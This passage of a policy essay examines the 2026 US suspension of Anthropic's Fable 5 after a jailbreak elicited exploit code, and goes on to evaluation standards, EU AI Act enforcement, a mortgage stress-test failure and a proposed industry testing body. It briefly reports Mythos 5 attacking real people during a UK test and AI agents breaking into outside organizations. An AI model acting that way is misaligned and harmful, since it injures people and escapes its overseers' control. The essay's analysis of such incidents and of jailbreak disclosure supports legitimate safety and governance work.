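### Was it a wrong block?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

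Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers." If the standard was that no one could ever get around a safeguard, the company was right, because nobody knows how to build a model that meets it. In the formula, f would be close to 1, and review would block nearly everything.

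The government may have had a narrower standard in mind. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On that standard, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards might matter because a bigger one could expose much greater abilities. But according to Anthropic, Amazon's technique had not exposed those abilities, so officials would have been acting on the possibility that someone would find a technique that did.

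Many security experts sided with the company. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16 (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, Axios, 2026). The signatories also argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could do what Amazon had shown (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Axios, 2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask.

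On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

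Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, it is hard to see what safety test Fable 5 failed on June 12 and passed on June 30.

On the public evidence, the order looks like a wrong block. It cut off everyone who used Fable 5 and the defenders using Mythos 5 to fix software, and some European lawmakers concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology they relied on. But much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and the government has not published its own. Officials may have been more worried about China than about Amazon's report. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats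 that motive as unconfirmed because the claim comes from anonymous sources.

The June dispute was about whether people could misuse Fable 5, and the published terms did not specifically address what the model might do by itself. Mythos 5 later turned out to be dangerous in that second way when it attacked real people during UK AISI's July test.

### What a published standard would have changed

Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to explain it. Their 12 questions, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), included which technical tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had judged them all by the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. With a good published standard, most of these questions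 would have had answers before June 12.

It would have helped most with the comparison. Officials could have given Amazon's prompts to a few other models and seen the results within hours. A rule requiring this check would probably have sent the dispute back to the company's engineers, unless officials found something Anthropic had missed.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a jailbreak is more serious if it gives attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to discover. If it adds nothing to what attackers already have, it gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in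 December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw. Every scanner detects it today, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

Amazon's jailbreak would also have rated zero or close to it, by Anthropic's account of the tests. But Anthropic drafted this scale after losing its two best models for more than two weeks, so it is unsurprising that the scale favors its side. A government might reasonably give more weight to what a jailbreak suggests about the rest of a model's defenses, and the two sides could at least have argued about that in advance.

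With a standard, Anthropic would also have known how to get its models back. Instead, it spent the 18 days before the controls were lifted negotiating with officials, some of whom reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. That was impossible, and experts would have said so if the government had published the demand as a pass mark. But if officials had ignored the experts, the published standard would have been worse than case-by-case judgment, because it would have applied to every company.

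An agreed test would not have settled other parts of the dispute, such as whether Anthropic took the first warnings seriously, whether a South Korean company should have had Mythos, or whether 90 minutes was a reasonable deadline. It also would not have removed Lutnick's power over exports. The Commerce Department had often used private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground." A court might have stopped it, but Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

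### The cost of delay

Critics of approval regulation argue that agencies worry far more about approving a harmful product than about delaying a good one. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, by Neil Chilson, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. Chilson cites expert estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims and their families know whom to blame, but the families of people who die waiting for a good drug, in what Chilson calls an "invisible graveyard," may never learn that the drug existed.

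Chilson is right about the incentive, and an AI regulator would have it too. Officials who approve a model that helps someone attack a hospital will have to explain themselves to Congress, but probably no one will notice if they block a model that would have helped the hospital fix its software.

But drug regulation has made serious mistakes in both directions. Thalidomide and Vioxx harmed people after reaching the market. About a third of the older drugs that the FDA reviewed did not work. Patients who took them may have missed out on better treatments, but nobody counted those patients either.

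A delay to an AI model should usually be much shorter than propranolol's, which lasted years. The 30 days in Trump's order are 7% to 10% of the 10 to 15 months that Chilson says models last. Customers can also keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the improvement, whereas some patients waiting for propranolol had no good substitute. If AI review grew to six months, Chilson's comparison would be much stronger, because many models would be close to obsolete when released.

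Chilson accepts that security teams should get powerful models early. Early access would remove some of the most harmful delays, as long as the government chose the teams quickly and by public criteria.

### The risk of political misuse

A government that can hold back a model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that an FDA for AI would invite such abuse, but that the White House's improvised version is worse. The FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can challenge those reasons. But Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence that it says the government presented only verbally. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that limits review to significant risks and subjects the reviewers to oversight.

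People had good reason to suspect that politics played a part in the Fable 5 case. The government had been fighting Anthropic for months, did not explain why it had singled out the company, and kept its letter secret. One person familiar with the order told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), a phrase that could mean almost anything.

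Revenge is not a complete explanation, however. The same month, the government asked OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was on much better terms with Trump, to restrict GPT-5.6. One of Anthropic's own investors had raised the alarm, and by Axios' account at least five other companies called officials too. Some may have been competitors, which suggests another kind of misuse, a company using the regulator against a rival.

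Londoño concludes that companies that refuse the government's supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But cooperating may not protect them either, which would give developers less reason to do it. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the government shut the model down anyway.

Rejecting formal review would not have prevented any of this, because Lutnick used powers that already existed. A law could make such powers harder to abuse by requiring written reasons, a deadline for each decision, an appeal to a court and the same tests for every company. Politicians and companies could still pressure the reviewers, as Merrell did when it complained to Kelsey's superiors, but a written test would make it easier to see when the reviewers had given in. If two models got the same score and the government blocked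 only one, the blocked company could use the scores as evidence in its appeal.

### Watching a product after release

Drug regulators don't have to get every decision right before a drug goes on sale, because they collect reports of side effects afterward and can act on them. The FDA sometimes approves a drug because it improves a surrogate marker, such as the size of a tumor, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. In some of these cases it asks for another study to confirm the benefit (*Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*). Early approval reduces delay, but it relies on the company to do the study.

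Companies often don't finish follow-up studies on time. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had made 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 (31%) and submitted another eight for the agency to review. The agency had not received a finished study for the other 51 (60%).

One reason may be that companies had often promised to do these studies but were not required to. About 90% of follow-up studies between 1990 and 2004 were agreed commitments, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, even though the FDA could require certain kinds. A law that took effect in March 2008 made the agency distinguish required studies from promised ones. The FDA also loses much of its leverage once a drug is on sale, because withdrawing it would hurt patients who depend on it.

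An AI regulator that allowed a model's release on condition of further testing would face the same problem on a shorter schedule. A five-year study is no use for a model that is replaced after a year. The regulator would need deadlines in weeks and a penalty milder than withdrawal, such as a limit on new customers. It could also refuse to start reviewing a developer's next model until the developer had finished the required testing of the last one. This would be an advantage over the FDA, because frontier developers release new models so often.

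Lutnick's terms for Fable 5 carry a penalty, since he can reimpose the controls, but the published versions include no deadlines and no measure of success. Anthropic's own promises, which are somewhat more specific, include early government access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testers. But they give no dates that an outsider could use to judge whether the company had broken one.

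### Reporting what goes wrong

Carpenter and Ezell note that in 2023 a US advisory committee proposed a reporting system for AI similar to the FDA's system for side effects. California already requires developers to report serious incidents. But a reporting system works only if the people who notice problems know where to report them.

Amazon's report reached the government because the company's chief executive happened to be on the phone with the White House. He spoke to the treasury secretary, not to the testers at CAISI who could have checked the claim. With a standing channel for such reports, it could have gone to CAISI first, and officials would have had a technical opinion before deciding whether to act.

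Researchers outside big companies have fewer options. Most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from the programs outsiders use to report security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. After the shutdown, Anthropic set up a program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a secrecy agreement, and can report it to other developers whose models have the same weakness. The program doesn't pay, and it excludes jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

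Reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how much people use a model, because a popular model can collect more reports than a less popular one even if it is safer. Drug regulators have this problem too, but an AI developer can solve it more easily because it runs the model for its customers and can count every conversation. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to investigate attacks. A regulator could ask for incident rates based on such records, as long as it protected customers' privacy.

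### Taking a model back

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 less than five hours after it received Lutnick's letter. No drug company could collect a drug from every pharmacy and home that fast. A developer can also take less drastic steps, such as tightening a classifier, suspending certain customers or sending risky requests to an older model. Anthropic could already do all three when the government demanded a shutdown.

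Being able to fix a model after release weakens the case for holding it back. Suppose monitoring and quick fixes would avert 60% of the harm from a dangerous model that got past review. Catching that model before release would then avert a further loss of only 400, instead of 1,000. In the first row of the table, the benefit of review would fall from 5 to 2, below its cost of 3.98. This assumes that the harm builds up slowly enough for somebody to notice. Switching a model off would do little good if it had already helped someone make a biological weapon.

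Developers can't do any of this for models with downloadable weights, because people run their own copies. Unlike pills, which run out or expire, a copy of a model works as well in ten years as it does today. Classifiers like Fable 5's are separate programs that run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads a model can run it without them.

For open models, the loss that review could avert stays at 1,000, so review may be worthwhile for an open model even when it isn't for a closed one. Yet the White House's framework leaves open models out. The order against Fable 5 had the same gap. While American security teams waited to get the model back, anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could still use it to find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

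## Whether review can begin before the standards do

The US government shut down Fable 5 without an agreed test of how dangerous a jailbreak was. One could conclude either that governments should finish their test standards before they review any models, or that nobody will finish the standards until review begins.

### Two arguments about order

The case for writing standards first has three main premises. Without a standard, officials will treat similar models differently. Developers can't challenge a decision if there is no rule to compare it with. And companies will learn to satisfy reviewers with paperwork, which is easy to produce and check. The case also depends on the standards arriving in a reasonable time if governments wait for them.

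The case for starting review first is that nobody will pay for good tests until the results have consequences, and that regulators learn what to ask for only by handling real submissions. This case also depends on the unstated assumption that a government can replace its clumsy early tests with better ones before they do much harm.

### How a test becomes a standard

A test usually starts as one research group's method. Other groups try it, and several laboratories may then run it on the same thing to see whether they get the same result. If they do, an expert body can publish voluntary guidance. A standards organization, such as ISO internationally or CEN and CENELEC in Europe, can turn the guidance into a formal standard, and a law or a regulator can then require people to follow it.

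| Stage | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research method | Many tests, with new ones appearing all the time |
| Repeated use | Several companies use the same virology test, in different versions |
| Comparison between laboratories | Government institutes have published three joint exercises |
| Guidance | A NIST draft, and an international document that covers the simpler tests |
| Formal standard | Europe's standards for high-risk AI are late, and frontier developers rely on a code of practice instead |
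| Legal force | EU duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |

Europe has therefore reached the last stage without finishing the one before it.

The comparisons between laboratories come from a network that nine countries and the European Union set up in November 2024. For its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B. They picked easy tests to compare their methods, not to learn about the model.

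When three AI safety institutes tested the same model on grade-school math problems, the American institute got a score of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing their code and records, they traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different software for picking out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which lowered the model's apparent error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%.

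A reading test produced a wider gap, and this time there was no mistake to fix. The American team spent longer improving its instructions and had the model reason before answering. It got 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. If the test had measured a dangerous ability and a law had restricted every model that scored above 80, the law would have restricted this model based on the American score but not the other two. An agreed cutoff is little use unless testers also agree on how to run the test.

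The network's second exercise, which the Australian Government describes in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents and revealed new problems. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. In the hacking tests, agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some failures may have been the testers' fault. Increasing the randomness of the models' output made one of them less accurate but hardly affected the other, so identical settings can put one model at a disadvantage.

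In December 2025 the network, with Britain as coordinator, replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science," according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members reached a preliminary consensus by February 2026. NIST said the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, such as its draft guide to automated benchmarks, then out for public comment.

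In July 2026, 20 months after its founding, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on the lessons of the exercises. The guidance advises testers to score every model's answers in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts to find out the most a model can do. They should record each change to the prompts, the reason for it and how it affected the results.

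The guidance covers only tests that software can grade, mainly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of whether AI helps novices, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up most of the tests governments rely on for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it has no pass marks. The network thinks much of its advice applies to agents too, and its members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

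### Europe tried both orders

The EU's AI Act includes an accidental experiment, because it handles two kinds of AI in opposite ways.

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the act relies on harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC write these at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. The standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The final dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. Waiting for standards has therefore delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by at least 16 months.

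The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule on August 2, 2025, without harmonised standards. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art," though no such protocols existed for many of the dangers.

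A code of practice fills the gap. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that a developer can sign the code or find another way to meet the requirements in its three chapters. The code requires a developer's tests to have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the conclusion holds outside the test) and reproducibility (somebody else can get the same result). These are good requirements, but they don't specify which test to use. Reproducibility can also be hard to achieve, as three government institutes found when they at first got different scores on grade-school math despite meeting weekly.

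The law also has no pass mark. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither the law nor its accompanying guidance explains how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. Companies decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

Officials are still working out what parts of the code mean. In October 2026, almost 15 months after the duties began, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addressed how companies should interpret the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report includes a checklist.

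The Commission could not enforce any of this until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In July it adopted rules for its own evaluations, including how it gets access to a model (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026). Its AI Office already has some experience with testing, as one of three network members that ran the hacking tests in the 2025 exercise, according to the European Commission.

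So far, though, the reported enforcement has consisted of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. In September, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman said the act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

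The first hard case arose in the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations. The AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts dispute whether the act covers these incidents. In November the Commission asked for further details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On December 6 it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open later that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

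This slow start is hard to blame on missing standards. The enforcement team has 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), and has to deal with dozens of companies. Lawfare cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Uuk describes an open letter that complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as test results. Even with a shared test, someone would still have to check those claims.

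The missing standards will probably matter more if the Commission tries to fine a company for inadequate testing. It would have to show that the tests fell short of the state of the art, and the company could reply that nobody had defined what the state of the art was. But starting early gave the Commission the legal power to demand answers about the summer's incidents. Under the timetable for high-risk AI, it would have had to wait until the end of 2027.

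### Which premises hold up

The Fable 5 case supports the worry about unequal treatment, because other models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. But an agency can treat developers alike by writing its own test and running it on all their models, as UK AISI does.

The premise about challenging decisions is weaker. To appeal, a company needs written reasons and a court that will hear the case, and both come from a law rather than a test standard. American drug companies could appeal refusals years before the FDA defined a proper trial. Standards make appeals more predictable, which can help either side.

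The worry about paperwork is partly justified, because a company can assign every responsibility in the European code to a named executive and still run poor tests. But companies can also treat a detailed standard as paperwork, as the American mortgage case below shows.

The premise that standards will arrive if governments wait has the least support. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the standards were not ready. The international network took 20 months to publish guidance on the easier part of the problem, and developers kept releasing models in the meantime.

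The argument for starting with review is also overstated. METR, SecureBio and UK AISI built serious tests without any regulator threatening to block a model, so people do invest in measurement before the results have legal consequences. Agreeing on what a result means has been much harder. Anthropic and its partners published their draft scale for rating jailbreaks only after the government had taken two models offline. One case can't prove that consequences were necessary, but companies have little reason to agree on a pass mark that might hold back their own products unless someone is threatening to do so anyway.

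Regulators can also learn a lot without real submissions. The three institutes used a public model and no legal powers to discover how much answer limits and prompts matter. But they could not have discovered what a company leaves out when it describes its own incidents. The AI Office found that by reading what OpenAI and Anthropic had sent. This knowledge can improve the next standard only if officials write it down. The NSA may be learning a lot from the classified American review, but the people who write public standards can't read the findings and so can't use them.

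Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone will design the right mix of rules for AI from scratch, and expect the mix to evolve through experiment. That is a reason to start early, provided governments replace their first tests. But American mortgage regulators failed to update a test when they could have.

### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to write a stress test to calculate how much capital each company needed to survive ten years of bad conditions. Each company would have to hold at least that much.

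OFHEO spent almost a decade developing the test, which took effect in 2002. In a paper published by Fannie Mae, prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" for a company that met the standard. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) explains why they were wrong.

The test had two main parts, a statistical model and a scenario for house prices. The model predicted how many borrowers would default, based on their loans and on house prices, and OFHEO had fitted it to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997. OFHEO then ran the model on a scenario copied from what had happened to house prices in Texas and neighboring states between 1984 and 1993. Prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters and later fell 11% from peak to trough. But mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so a scenario meant to be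 severe was mild during the riskiest period.

Both companies held more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. House prices then fell by almost 18%. The government took over both companies in September 2008, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

The model had gone badly out of date. In the older data, a borrower with a very small down payment was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down at least 40%. In data from 2001 to 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. OFHEO never refitted the model. At the end of 2007, it would have predicted that about 0.5% of the companies' standard 30-year loans would default within two years, but the actual rate was about 2%.

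Frame and colleagues rebuilt this part of the test to see when a better version would have shown a warning sign. The table shows when the estimated losses on these loans first exceeded the legal minimum capital, 0.45% of the loans' value.

| Default model | House prices in the test | Losses exceeded the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Published scenario | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Refitted every quarter | Published scenario | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
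| As published | What happened after 2006 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted, with credit scores, local unemployment and other data added | What happened after 2006 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The published test produced its warning in the quarter when the companies failed. The best version would have warned about two years ahead, but it depended on how house prices would move, which no regulator in 2006 could have known. Refitting the model alone required no foresight and would have produced the warning three quarters earlier than the published test did.

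The test also covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. Congress's auditors had advised against estimating future loans because the estimates would be speculative. A test of an AI model on release day has the same limit, since it can't cover what customers will later build with the model.

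OFHEO had reasons for leaving the test alone. The law required it to publish a test detailed enough for anyone with the data to apply, so it printed every equation and number in the Federal Register. Changing the test materially would have been administratively cumbersome. Its acting director had also promised in 1999 that the model would not be "a black box." The companies were also powerful. They spent $172.4 million lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year.

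Frame and colleagues think that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac knew exactly which risks the regulator was counting and could have taken on others, though the study does not show that they deliberately did so. The temptation may be stronger in AI, because a developer can train a model directly on a published test.

AI tests also become outdated faster than mortgage models. In the July 2025 exercise, testers found that doubling an agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but they warned that this might not hold for more capable models. Nine months later, UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens. If a government had written the 2.5 million limit into law in 2025, its official test of Mythos Preview would have allowed a fortieth as many tokens as UK AISI did and could have badly underestimated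 the model.

The mortgage case shows the danger of freezing a test. The stress scenario was public, and for years anyone could read that it began with rising prices, but OFHEO still didn't change it. Keeping the test secret would not have solved the problem, because OFHEO could have kept a bad scenario for just as long. A standard needs someone with the duty to update it and enough independence to do so when the companies object.

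### Designs that need only part of a standard

A government can start review with some layers of a standard in place and add the rest later. The table lists six ways to do this.

| Design | What it needs on day one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers file test plans in advance | A reporting format | A weak plan still complies |
| A regulator approves each plan | A list of dangers, a reporting format and expert staff | Different reviewers may demand different things |
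| Minimum reporting rules | A reporting format | Companies' tests may still not be comparable |
| A gate for one danger | All four layers, for that danger only | Other dangers go through |
| Standards that expire | Whichever layers the standard covers, plus an end date | No rule may be ready to replace the old one |
| A supervised industry body | A list of dangers while voluntary, all four layers once compulsory | The industry may control it |

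Filing test plans in advance is the easiest first step. After the confusion over the math test, the three institutes discussed registering their experiments beforehand. If each had filed a plan stating its answer limit and scoring method, they could have spotted the differences before running the test. But filing a plan would not prevent a developer from choosing an easy test.

A regulator that had to approve each test plan could reject tests that are too easy. The workload looks manageable. If ten developers each released three models a year and tested each model for three dangers, with a separate plan for each danger, the regulator would review 90 plans a year, or fewer than two a week. If two specialists needed a week for each plan, the reviews would take about four full-time people.

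This design would also help to create a standard. After a year, the regulator would have dozens of approved plans and could see which token limits, tools and scoring methods had worked. If it published the parts that don't help attackers, the next developer could copy an approved plan instead of writing a new one. Reviewers would disagree less as the collection grew. The design comes closest to what supporters of early review want, because officials would learn from real submissions.

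Minimum reporting rules, which specify how companies must describe their tests but not which tests to run, suit a government with fewer experts. They should also last longer than a fixed test, because a duty to disclose the token limit still applies after a particular limit, such as 2.5 million tokens, goes out of date.

A regulator could be given the power to block releases over one danger without waiting for standards in every field. Hacking is the obvious candidate, since its tests are the most mature. Just Security's article proposes something similar, a power to pause a release when a model crosses a threshold set in advance, "akin to a stress test for financial institutions." It favors thresholds based on serious harm, and cites California's definition of a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But hacking tests don't measure deaths or damage. Somebody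 would have to decide which score makes that much harm likely enough to justify a pause, and nobody has agreed on that score.

A standard could also carry an end date. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so a one-year limit would not be too short. It is harder to decide what should happen if officials miss the deadline. Keeping the old test in force could repeat what happened with OFHEO, but if no test applies, developers gain by delaying the new one. A better rule would let the agency use its own judgment until it has a replacement, which would give developers who want predictable decisions a reason to help write the new test.

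### A FINRA for AI

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that an industry body test frontier models under government supervision. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the American brokerage firms that fund it and is itself supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to go through it before deploying a frontier model in the United States.

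The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Its three authors include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser at NIST. They think the form is reasonable but list five unsettled questions: independence, national security, legitimacy abroad, access to models and talent, and measurement.

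An industry body could pay enough to hire good testers, and it could change a test faster than Congress can change a law, which would help with the problem that ruined the mortgage test. But companies would be funding the people who judge them, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008. FINRA addresses this by having more public members than industry members on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that public members can have conflicts of interest too, and that these can change over time.

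They would use only money from outside the industry to pay the people who define "safe" and "tested," but let companies pay for shared testing equipment and software. This would protect the parts of a standard that companies have the most reason to weaken. OFHEO's history suggests that this may not be enough, since OFHEO was a government agency and the companies it regulated still influenced its budget through Congress. Fixing the funding for several years at a time would make such pressure harder to apply.

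Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed keeping the job in government. Their bill, introduced in September 2026, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reported. A public board would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it might struggle to hire people AI companies also want.

Hassabis's voluntary stage would let testers compare methods and find mistakes before anyone's product depended on the results. The move to compulsory testing would be harder, because somebody would have to decide when the process works well enough. Companies that had done well on the voluntary tests would want to keep them, even if they had become too easy for newer models.
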